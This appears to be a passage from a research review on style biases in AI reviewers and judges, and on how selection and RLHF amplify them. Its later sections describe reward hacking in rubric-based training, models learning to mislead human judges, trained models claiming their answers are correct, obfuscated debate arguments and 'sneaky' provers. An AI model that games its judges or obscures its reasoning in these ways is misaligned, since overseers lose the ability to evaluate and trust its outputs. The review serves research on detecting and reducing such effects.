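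The rewrites may have been too mild to have an effect. The native versions had an average Fog index of 17.4 and the non-native ones 16.8, a much smaller gap than the one between Armstrong's easy and original passages. However, the models could tell the versions apart. When told to put substantial weight on style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the ratio was 4.3.

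The written reviews show the same pattern. The reviewers praised the presentation of the native versions slightly more often and criticised it slightly less often, but this didn't systematically change their scores. A fair referee would do much the same. The reviews of the confident versions were also more positive about the papers' methodology, theory and contribution, which the rewriting wasn't supposed to change.

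Human readers may do worse on this test. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and others (2020), which found preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when its abstract is in non-native-like English. But they also cite Kousha and Thelwall, who found that in many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of research correlated more strongly with linguistic complexity than experts' ratings did. Those ratings were of different papers, so the complex ones may have differed in other ways. The rewriting experiment avoids this problem, but it kept the papers' technical terms the same and so didn't test needless jargon.

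### Papers written or polished by AI

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how AI reviewers treat writing by other AI models. They took 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had an AI system write papers from the same keywords. The system searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and predicted the results instead of running them. An AI reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 then put every paper through a simulated conference, with three reviews, an author reply and a final summary.

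The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.94. In pairs of papers with the same keywords, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. The reviewer therefore tended to give higher scores to papers with invented results, although it had no way to detect this.

Human readers did not share the preference. Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs with the biggest gaps in favour of the AI paper, and two readers judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. The readers chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. If the readers had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. So the comparison gives good reason to doubt the AI reviewer's ranking of these pairs, but only weak evidence that people prefer the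 human papers.

Li and colleagues also had an AI model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model had polished 40% of the text. That increase could matter in this simulation, where a paper needed a 6 for acceptance.

Some of that gain may be due to chance. The full set of human papers averaged 5.94, so the polished ones seem to have been a weaker subset. Papers with low scores usually score a little higher when judged again, because part of the low score was bad luck. Re-scoring the same papers without polishing would show how much of the gain is due to chance. But scores also rose with the share of the text that the model had polished, which chance wouldn't explain.

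It is unclear which feature of AI writing the reviewer liked. AI-written papers used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Across all 200 papers, scores had a correlation of 0.19 with a formula based on word and sentence length, and 0.28 with variety of vocabulary. But the AI-written papers scored higher as a group, so anything typical of AI writing would correlate with the score, even if the reviewer ignored it.

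Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation" also tended to score lower. Like the penalty for hedging, this would hurt authors who dwell on what could be wrong. The lower scores could also reflect a reviewer bias against the papers' topics, which often concerned the faults of AI systems.

The models in this study are old by October 2026. DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, so the reviewer may have given higher scores to writing in the style of its own model family. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o and a Gemini 2.5 model also gave the AI papers higher average scores on the three topics where Li and colleagues tried them.

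### A reviewer that never changed

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, used an AI reviewer to find out whether human reviewers had changed. If papers full of long words scored well in 2018 but not in 2025, human scores alone can't show whether reviewers stopped rewarding long words or the papers containing them got worse.

Zheng's solution was to add a reviewer whose standards stayed the same. Other researchers had published 81,850 AI reviews of ICLR papers submitted between 2018 and 2025, all generated between February and April 2025 with one family of models and one prompt. Changes in the papers should affect the AI's scores as well as the human ones, so Zheng attributes any remaining difference in trend to the human reviewers.

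The study covers 32,638 submissions and 124,615 human reviews. For each abstract, Zheng counted the syllables in words of three or more syllables and divided by the length of the text, using a list of machine-learning terms to separate the field's jargon from other long words. Zheng also measured the abstract's length and how much its sentences varied in length.

Zheng then estimated the weight of each measure in a paper's score in each year, holding the other measures fixed. A weight of 0.1 means that an abstract one standard deviation above average on that measure tends to score 0.1 standard deviations higher.

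| Year | Non-technical long words, human reviewers | Non-technical long words, AI reviewer | Technical terms, human reviewers | Technical terms, AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| 2019 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 2020 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 2021 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 2022 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 2023 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
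| 2024 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | 0.082 | −0.013 | 0.018 |

The weight human reviewers gave to non-technical long words fell from 0.142 to −0.015, while the AI reviewer's stayed at about 0.08. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists to check whether the divergence was specific to these words. None of the random lists produced as large a difference in trend.

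Comparing only the first and last years exaggerates the fall, because the 2018 figure comes from only 922 papers and is very uncertain. The human weight was already close to zero in 2020 and then recovered for two years. When Zheng pooled the years 2018–2020 and compared them with 2023–2025, the human weight had fallen by 0.049 and the AI's by 0.008, which chance could easily explain. The effects are also small. All the measures together explained about 2% of the variation in human scores in 2018 and about 0.2% by 2025.

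Zheng suggests that reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary because AI models had made it easy to produce. If so, they made the same adjustment that readers of obscure philosophy should make once shallow authors learn to write obscurely. But the timing doesn't fit very well. The weight human reviewers gave to elaborate vocabulary was near zero from the 2023 conference onward, and that year's papers predate ChatGPT's release. Such vocabulary became much more common only in the 2024 papers. Zheng acknowledges that a simple change in taste would look the same in the data.

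### Does the AI reviewer's steady weight show a bias?

The AI reviewer's weight of 0.08 is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that long words raised the scores. Authors who write elaborate abstracts may also write better papers, and the AI read the whole paper. The rewriting experiment varied the vocabulary within the same paper and found almost no effect on scores. Together, these results suggest that part of the 0.08 comes from other differences between the papers, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and the rewrites were mild.

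The AI reviewer gave technical terms close to zero weight in most years. In 2023–2025, an abstract at the 90th percentile for jargon scored only 0.019 standard deviations higher than an average one. This is probably the largest comparison of jargon with AI scores. But most technical terms in a machine-learning abstract are there because the topic requires them, so the result is weak evidence about jargon that a philosopher adds to sound expert.

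Zheng measured vocabulary only in abstracts, because full texts are easier to find for accepted papers and using them would have skewed the sample. The AI reviewer read the latest version of each paper, which the authors had often revised, while Zheng mostly measured the abstract as first submitted. The findings also cover only one model family and one prompt.

The method assumes that changes in the papers would push human and AI scores in the same direction. The random word lists make this more plausible but can't guarantee it. Zheng's design also assumes that the AI reviewer reads every year's papers in the same way. But a model from 2025 may have seen the older papers in its training data, perhaps along with which ones succeeded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose training data ended before the conference's decisions. Some human reviewers also now use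 AI to write their reviews. If this pulled the human scores towards the AI's, the real divergence was larger than Zheng's figures.

The AI reviewer's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.245, not far below the correlation of about 0.34 that Zheng cites for agreement between journal reviewers. However, human reviewers gave some credit for varied sentence length, which the AI ignored, and the AI gave some credit for long words, which human reviewers had stopped rewarding. AI and human reviewers can therefore agree modestly overall while scoring for different reasons.

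### Cues that researchers have tested on AI judges

No published study seems to have repeated Eriksson's experiment, or the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience, with an AI judge. The nearest tests use other irrelevant additions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested whether judges choosing between two answers react to a fake citation, padding, an emotional tone or a claim that most people prefer one answer, among other additions. A fake citation is perhaps the closest of these to a borrowed equation, since both make a text appear to rest on something a reader could check.

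They also sent each original question twice to separate bias from ordinary inconsistency. If, for example, a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when someone adds a citation and 3% when it gets the same question again, the citation accounts for about 9 percentage points. They counted a judge as biased only if they could be fairly confident that this excess was above 5 points.

Seven of the judges were language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other eight were typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Every typed decision model showed a bias in at least three of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased and rarely changed their verdict when the two answers swapped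 places.

These results suggest that the newest language models resist many irrelevant cues better than cheaper judges do. This could matter in practice because the typed decision models cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, and that price will tempt people who need many judgements.

An earlier study, *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that irrelevant additions usually lower the score. It took good answers to 50 questions, made eleven altered versions of each, and had six AI judges score the answers one at a time. GPT-4o gave the original answers an average of 9.12 out of 10, the padded ones 8.78 and those with an irrelevant or false reference 3.94. Most of the other judges also scored the altered answers lower.

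This is weaker evidence against inflation than it looks, because Gao and colleagues picked the 50 original answers for their high scores, which left very little room for an addition to raise them. A fairer test would start from mediocre answers, since irrelevant technical language seems to help circular explanations and harm good ones. They also say they kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o scored it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94 from the same model. They name technical jargon as something an AI judge might favour, but none of the eleven alterations tests it.

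### Profound nonsense

People rate random buzzwords as somewhat profound, and older AI models seem to have rated them even higher. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg et al., 2023) compared human ratings of mundane, motivational and nonsensical pseudo-profound statements with ratings from GPT-4 and several other models. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings across statements, but all except one model overestimated how profound the nonsense was.

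Models have changed so much since 2023 that this result is mainly of historical interest. The test would be easy to repeat with current models, but a good repeat would need new statements. The old ones have been on the internet for a decade, often labelled "bullshit", so a model could recognise them without detecting that they are meaningless. Even with new statements, the test would show only whether a model rates single sentences as profound, whereas a judge of philosophy has to follow an argument.

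### Judging philosophical arguments

The best evidence on philosophy comes from 951 critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected. The critiques respond to 442 short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1, and the definitions of several scores are useful for studying presentation.

Clarity measures how well a reader can pin down what a critique means after some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity. Dead weight includes phrases that sound substantial but give no information, such as the complaint that a text ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any, but not ordinary wordiness. An appeal to authority gets no credit for strength. Even a perfect refutation may get only half marks overall if the critique is unclear and rambling. An expert who follows these instructions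 should give no credit for empty jargon and mark down obscurity.

Cooper and colleagues then measured how far AI models' scores were from those of their main rater, Emery Cooper. Half of this measure is the gap between the two overall scores, and the other half is mostly a weighted average of the gaps on the separate scores. An average of 0.2 means the model was off by about a fifth of the scale. GPT-5, the best model they tried, averaged 0.208 on the 209 critiques that a second expert had also rated, and the second expert averaged 0.139.

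| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were 28% to 50% further from Cooper's than those of the three human raters were. The human raters worked on the same project and probably share some philosophical views, so other philosophers might have disagreed with Cooper more. These scores are from September 2025, and no results for 2026 models seem to be public. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so the gap has probably narrowed. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, unlike in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues guess this is because companies train such reasoning mainly on problems whose answers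 are easy to check.

The distance from Cooper doesn't show why a model was wrong, so it can't show whether style misled it. The collection could even reward a stylistic bias. AI models wrote about half the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques were nearly always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well by recognising the kind of writing without judging the argument.

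The paper reproduces one of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes, which involved a critique of an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought".

This objection fails because the first premise only reports what someone believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. The weak point is the second premise, which already makes a moral claim by saying that all her beliefs, including that one, are true. A different critique made this point, and the experts gave it nearly full marks. They gave the failed critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it focused and "devastating".

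The failed critique is two short sentences in plain words, and the experts gave it full marks for clarity, so this doesn't look like a case of impressive philosophical language misleading a model. Claude Opus 4 seems to have matched the critique to a familiar warning about smuggling values into factual premises, without checking whether the warning applied. If presentation contributed at all, the case is closer to Nguyen's worry that people can stop checking a thought because it is clear and familiar.

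The collection could still give a first hint about how style affects a model's ratings. Researchers could check whether the critiques a model overrates contain more technical terms or have higher dead weight scores than those it underrates. They would need to analyze human-written and AI-written critiques separately, since the two differ in both style and quality. This would need no new expert ratings, but critiques with more jargon also differ in content, so only an experiment could show whether style itself changes the ratings.

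### The missing experiment

A direct test would have experts and current AI models judge the same philosophical arguments, each written plainly and also with formulas, jargon or obscure prose. The test could include the versions of the argument about lying.

It would also need two controls. One is a second plain version, worded differently and about as long as the versions with added formalism or jargon. The other is a version with a real improvement, such as adding the word "merely" to the argument about lying. A judge that doesn't rate the improved version higher can't be judging the argument very well, so if it also gave no extra credit for the formula, that would be little evidence that it is unbiased.

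The improved version would also make humans and models easier to compare, even if they use the rating scale differently. Suppose the improvement raises a model's score by 10 points and the experts' scores by 8, while the formula raises the model's score by 5 and leaves the experts' scores unchanged. The formula then has half the effect of a real improvement on the model and no effect on the experts.

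Before anyone rates the texts, other philosophers should restate each rewritten version in their own words, without seeing the plain one. If their restatements differ from the plain argument, the rewriting has changed the content. Many of the obscure versions would probably fail this check. The researchers could still use them, but should report their results separately.

Each expert should see only one version of an argument, while the models should score every version several times, in separate sessions. The texts should include both weak and strong arguments, and should be new so that a model can't recall what philosophers have said about them. Telling some of the AI judges to reward style would also help confirm that the experiment can detect a bias when there is one.

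How many arguments would this take? For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two versions of the same arguments, the usual approximation is

n = 7.84 / d²

With d = 0.2, about the size of Eriksson's effect, this gives 196 arguments. Two hundred arguments in six versions, with two expert ratings per version, make 2,400 ratings. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so at ten minutes each the experts would spend about 400 hours. That is a lot of work for philosophers but not unrealistic, since Cooper and colleagues already have 1,458 ratings.

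The raters could use Cooper and colleagues' scoring system with one change. Its definition of dead weight excludes mere wordiness, so the instructions would have to specify whether a formula that repeats the previous sentence counts as dead weight or harmless elaboration. The most informative result would be a higher *strength* score for the version with the formula.

Researchers could run the AI half of the experiment cheaply and without the experts. But if a model scored the jargon version higher, they would have only their own judgment that the jargon had added nothing. The experts' ratings would show whether people who know the subject also see an improvement.

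## Would training or selecting for judges' approval amplify these biases?

A judge with a slight bias toward jargon does little damage by overrating one paper. The damage can grow when an author writes a hundred versions and submits the one that judge scores highest, or when a company trains a language model on such scores. How much it grows depends mainly on how much the versions differ in merit. Researchers have seen overconfidence, claims of correctness and odd verbal habits become more common in models trained this way, but nobody seems to have measured whether jargon or formalism does too.

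### Picking the best of 100 drafts

Suppose that a judge scores drafts like this:

score = quality + 0.3 × style

Style stands for any empty feature the judge likes, such as needless technical terms, and is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across drafts. The judge's bias is fairly small, since one point of quality raises the score as much as more than three points of style. An author writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

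Assume that quality and style both follow a bell curve, that they vary independently, and that the judge's extra credit rises in a straight line with style. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + 0.09), and the winner beats the average draft by these amounts:

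gain in quality = 2.51 × σ² / √(σ² + 0.09)

gain in style = 2.51 × 0.3 / √(σ² + 0.09)

| Standard deviation of quality | Winner's gain in quality | Gain with an unbiased judge | Winner's gain in style | Share of the higher score that comes from style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.51 | 0.72 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 100% |

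The judge is the same in every row, but its bias hardly matters when the drafts differ as much in quality as in style. When the standard deviation of quality is 0.3, quality and style contribute equally to the winner's score. When it is only 0.2, the winner is barely better than the average draft but much more stylish.

A hundred conference papers by different people probably resemble the first row. A hundred drafts of one argument by one language model probably resemble the third, because they make much the same case in different words. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with quality in the first row and 0.55 in the third, so anyone who tests a judge on the papers could overestimate how well it will judge the drafts.

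Writing more drafts doesn't improve quality much. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 across drafts, the winner of 1,000 drafts beats the average draft by 0.36 in quality and 2.70 in style.

Even so, the winner is better than the average draft whenever the drafts differ in quality at all. The bias reduces the benefit of selection but doesn't reverse it. That can change if adding style lowers quality, for example because the author cuts an example to make room for a formula. In the third row, the winner would be worse than the average draft if the correlation between quality and style were below −0.67, and 0.11 points worse if it were −0.8.

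The least realistic assumption is that a judge's approval rises in a straight line with jargon. A judge may like a little jargon and dislike a lot, as the management professors in Armstrong's study perhaps did with difficult prose, and then selection would stop adding jargon at some point. But a few strange drafts might fool the judge completely, and picking the top-scoring draft would tend to select them.

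### Training and polishing

Picking the best draft only selects among drafts that already exist, and it doesn't make the next batch more stylish. Reinforcement learning can, because it changes the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they will prefer, and a language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Whatever the reward model overrates can then appear in every later answer.

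This training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal outcome:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A small β means a weak penalty. Suppose the reward is the judge's score from the example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for quality. Training then raises average quality by 0.04/β and average style by 0.3/β. With β = 0.1, quality rises by 0.4 and style by 3. Style gains 7.5 times as much as quality, the same ratio as when the author picks the best draft. The author would need to choose from nearly 4,000 drafts to match these gains, whereas training produces them in the average answer.

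The third way to seek approval is for authors to polish a finished paper. If the claims and evidence stay the same, quality can't vary, so any gain in approval comes from style, as in the last row of the table. An author with access to an AI reviewer can try as many wordings as they like before submitting. In the ICLR abstracts that Zheng studied, the measure of non-technical long words rose by 32% between 2018 and 2025 and the measure of technical terms by 8%, which is consistent with more polishing. But authors may use AI models because they make writing easier rather than to win approval, and the rise in technical terms may reflect a change in topics.

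### What reward models prefer

The best evidence on jargon comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models and AI judges. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon. For example, it rewrote a plain answer that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight to begin with the claim that physical activity facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, the researchers rewrote each altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

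The four reward models preferred versions with jargon and vague versions much more often than people did. For both features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people, especially on length and vagueness. All seven models are now old, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models still have biases, including a preference for the writing style of particular model families.

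Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A slight preference in the data may therefore have become a strong one in the models. The raters weren't necessarily biased, since the answers with jargon may have been slightly better on average, just as informative answers tend to be longer.

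The study tested only the judges and didn't train a language model to please them.

### What happens after training

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on training for human approval, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. People approved more of the models' results after the training, but the results were no more accurate, and people accepted more wrong ones.

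In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined that paper's code and found serious problems. In the question-answering task, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the original effect disappeared.

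The effect also disappeared when the critics used the newer model but still left the text out, although accuracy was then barely above chance. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the original result seems fragile. The critics tested only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept the general claim that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

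Hiding the story from the judge is unrealistic for ordinary training, but it is closer to judging philosophy, where there is no answer key either. The two still differ because much of a philosophical argument is on the page. A reader can notice that "using people" also covers taking a taxi, but a judge who can't see the story can't tell that a quotation is invented. Bad philosophical arguments should therefore be easier to catch than the bad arguments in this experiment, except when they depend on facts or technical results the judge can't check.

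More recent studies use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model began during training to claim that its answers were correct, and the judge could give such answers high scores. When the researchers told the judge not to give credit for those claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions also required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion, so stricter marking in general may explain some of the fall.

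In philosophy, a model might learn to end an argument with "this fully answers the objection", which is easy to read but adds no support.

A better judge doesn't fully solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the model it started from. The trained model won when strong AI judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without one, winning at most 37.6% of those comparisons in any run. The judges applied the rubric correctly, but it left out some qualities of a good answer, such as relevance and brevity.

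Both studies are about rubrics for general and scientific questions. A philosophy rubric that gave points for considering objections might fail in a similar way, because a model could learn to mention many objections without answering any of them well.

Verbal habits can also spread by accident. OpenAI noticed that its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins for no good reason. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, uses of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes.

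OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the personality and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also had the habit of mentioning goblins. Goblins are harmless and easy to spot, but a growing tendency to use words like "doxastic" would be harder to notice, because each use might serve a purpose in a philosophical text.

### Has anyone seen jargon or formalism grow?

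No published study seems to have counted technical terms or needless symbols in a model's philosophical arguments before and after training for approval. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that some reward models give higher scores to writing that uses jargon, and the goblin case shows that a stylistic preference in the reward can spread through a model's writing. Training for approval could therefore plausibly increase jargon, but a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, or another part of the reward that penalizes jargon, could prevent it.

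For needless formalism there isn't even the first half of the evidence, since nobody has shown that a reward model prefers it.

The closest evidence on obscurity comes from training for correctness rather than judges' approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues found that when they trained a model only to solve problems correctly, its solutions became hard for people to check in limited time. The training didn't reward obscurity, but it didn't reward clarity either. A model trained on the verdicts of strong AI judges might become hard for people to follow for the same reason, if those judges can follow dense reasoning that people can't.

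AI judges that favour strange prose could also push a model towards obscurity. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests in which Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched variations of a simple text. The models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Training a model on those ratings would reward such prose. But Heilig tested literary writing, where strangeness can be a merit, so the models might still mark it down in an argument.

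Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that jargon moved human judges of AI debates 7.2 percentage points towards the side using it, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### The drift may run towards false clarity

General users may push a model in the opposite direction. In most of the experiments on difficult prose, readers preferred the easier version. The people who judged Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers favored lists about as much as the reward models did, but favored jargon much less. Training mainly on ordinary users' approval may therefore produce tidy, confident answers with few technical words.

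Those answers can still be overrated. Here is how such a model might present the argument about lying:

1. Lying uses the listener as a tool.
2. Using a person as a tool is always wrong.
3. Therefore, lying is wrong.

*This simple argument shows exactly why honesty matters.*

The argument is valid and free of jargon, but its second step is false, as the taxi example showed. The numbering and the last sentence make the matter seem settled, which is the danger Nguyen sees in the feeling of clarity. An expert would probably catch the mistake, but a lay reader may not look for one.

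Lamparth and colleagues' main experiment shows that correcting one fault of style can produce another. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with and without a penalty for long answers. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects.

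They call this "reward bias substitution". A version of it appears in the numerical model. Suppose a judge gives jargon and a confident tone a weight of 0.3 each, the two vary independently, and quality again has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of 100 drafts then gains 1.60 in jargon, 1.60 in confidence and 0.21 in quality. If the judge stops rewarding jargon, the gain in confidence rises to 2.09, while the gain in quality rises only to 0.28. Confidence increases because it has more influence on which draft the author picks once jargon no longer affects the score.

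In this example, the correction still helps a little, but in the experiment accuracy fell, probably because a short, confident answer leaves out the doubts and details that help a model get a fact right. Someone who trains a model to avoid jargon in philosophy should therefore also check whether it has stopped hedging or dropped distinctions that need a technical term.

Which biases grow depends on who judges. Reward models like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested could push writing towards jargon and vagueness, ordinary users towards tidy lists, and AI reviewers of scientific papers towards confident wording. These predictions are based on what each judge prefers, and only the growth of overconfidence has direct support from a training experiment. The effect of seeking specialist philosophers' approval is the hardest to predict, because nobody has measured what they reward.

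### Changing how judges score

One safeguard is to score clarity and irrelevant material separately, as Cooper and colleagues do. They included clarity partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem from research on debates between AI systems. A debater can make an argument so complicated that it must contain a mistake, but neither the opponent nor the judge can find it. If the judge must accept whatever nobody has refuted, the complicated argument wins. Scoring clarity lets the judge mark the argument down without finding the mistake.

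Scoring strength, clarity and relevance separately only helps if a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. If a referee adds the scores up, a model can still gain by raising whichever is easiest to fake. It seems better to require a minimum clarity score before the strength score counts, similar to how Cooper and colleagues ignore a rater's strength scores for very unclear critiques. Even so, the rubric experiments suggest that optimisation would then exploit whatever the scores don't measure.

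Another safeguard is to have someone restate the argument in plain words and score the restatement. This removes most of the style and any irrelevant formula. It could also remove a formula that matters, so the judge should be able to ask for the original. Restating can also add mistakes. A charitable restater may improve on the author's argument, and Zheng cites research in which models asked only to correct grammar still changed the meaning. Having two people restate the text independently would help catch such changes.

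The numerical model gives a rough idea of how accurate the restatements must be. If they remove style completely but add random errors to the scores, the judge picks better drafts than before as long as the standard deviation of those errors is below 0.3, the spread that style was adding to the scores.

The table uses the same 100 drafts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for quality, to compare this with other changes:

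| Judge | Winner's gain in quality | Winner's gain in style |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.28 | 2.09 |
| Judge who gives half as much credit for style | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Judge who scores restatements, with errors of 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Average of five judges who each like a different style | 0.42 | 0.62 in each style |
| Unbiased judge with no errors | 0.50 | 0 |

Halving the bias recovers more than half of the lost quality, so an imperfect correction is worth making. Averaging several judges works well only if their biases differ. AI judges trained on similar data may share the same biases, and their average would then be as biased as any one of them.

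### Using expert judges

Experts seem to give less credit for irrelevant material from their own field, but they are slow and expensive. The model suggests that having them read only a few drafts could work well. An unbiased expert who made no errors and read eight of the drafts would pick one 0.28 better than average, as good as the biased judge's pick from 100. At ten minutes per draft, that would take 80 minutes.

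Experts are most useful when the drafts are similar in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the expert would have to read about 75 drafts to match the biased judge, so it makes more sense for the AI judge to do most of the sorting. Real experts also make errors and may themselves be biased toward formalism, so they would need to read more than eight drafts. Choosing one final draft also differs from training, which may require judging many thousands of answers.

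### Checking what judges reward

Judges' preferences and the writing they see both change. Zheng warns that an AI judge set up to match past human preferences can drift away from current ones while its overall agreement with people still looks normal. The remedy is to keep measuring how much jargon, length or confidence affects each judge's ratings, ideally by comparing its ratings of rewritten versions of the same text.

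The choice of answers for the judge to score in these checks matters as much as how often the checks are done. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no test on a fixed set of ordinary answers can tell whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or gone too far. Training produces different answers from those in the test, which is the problem with the judge whose correlation with quality falls from 0.96 to 0.55. None of the 30 published corrections they examined came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked. They recommend testing corrections on the highest-scoring of many answers or on a trained model's answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy.

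Cooper and colleagues have already selected for judges' approval on a small scale. They generated many critiques with AI models, had their best AI judges rate them, and added some of the highly rated ones to the collection for the experts to score. Some were good and others bad. Because the researchers chose the critiques by hand for interest and variety, we can't tell from the collection how often the judges' favourites are bad. A random sample of the favourites could show this, and counting the technical terms in it would show whether selection by an AI judge favours jargon.

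Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature, so the models learned that a bad answer could contain jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and by 22.8 for vagueness, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been overrating either feature before, so the retraining overcorrected them. For philosophy, the pairs would have to include good arguments that need their technical terms, or the reward model might learn to penalize all technical terms.

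Researchers have suggested similar repairs for rubrics. *CARE* (2026) rewrites a rubric that has a loophole and adds a criterion to one that fails to cover a new trick, making these updates during training as tricks appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects before training starts, and mentions a method that drops some criteria at random at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. These methods need someone or something to notice the trick. A list of known tricks in philosophy would have to include needless formulas, and perhaps appeals to theorems that don't support the claims being made.

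### Training for arguments that others can check

Kirchner and colleagues use prover-verifier games to try to make a model's writing easier to check. They train a small "verifier" model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger "prover" model to write solutions that convince the verifier. The prover writes correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trains on both, so over several rounds it gets harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to make its reasoning easier to follow.

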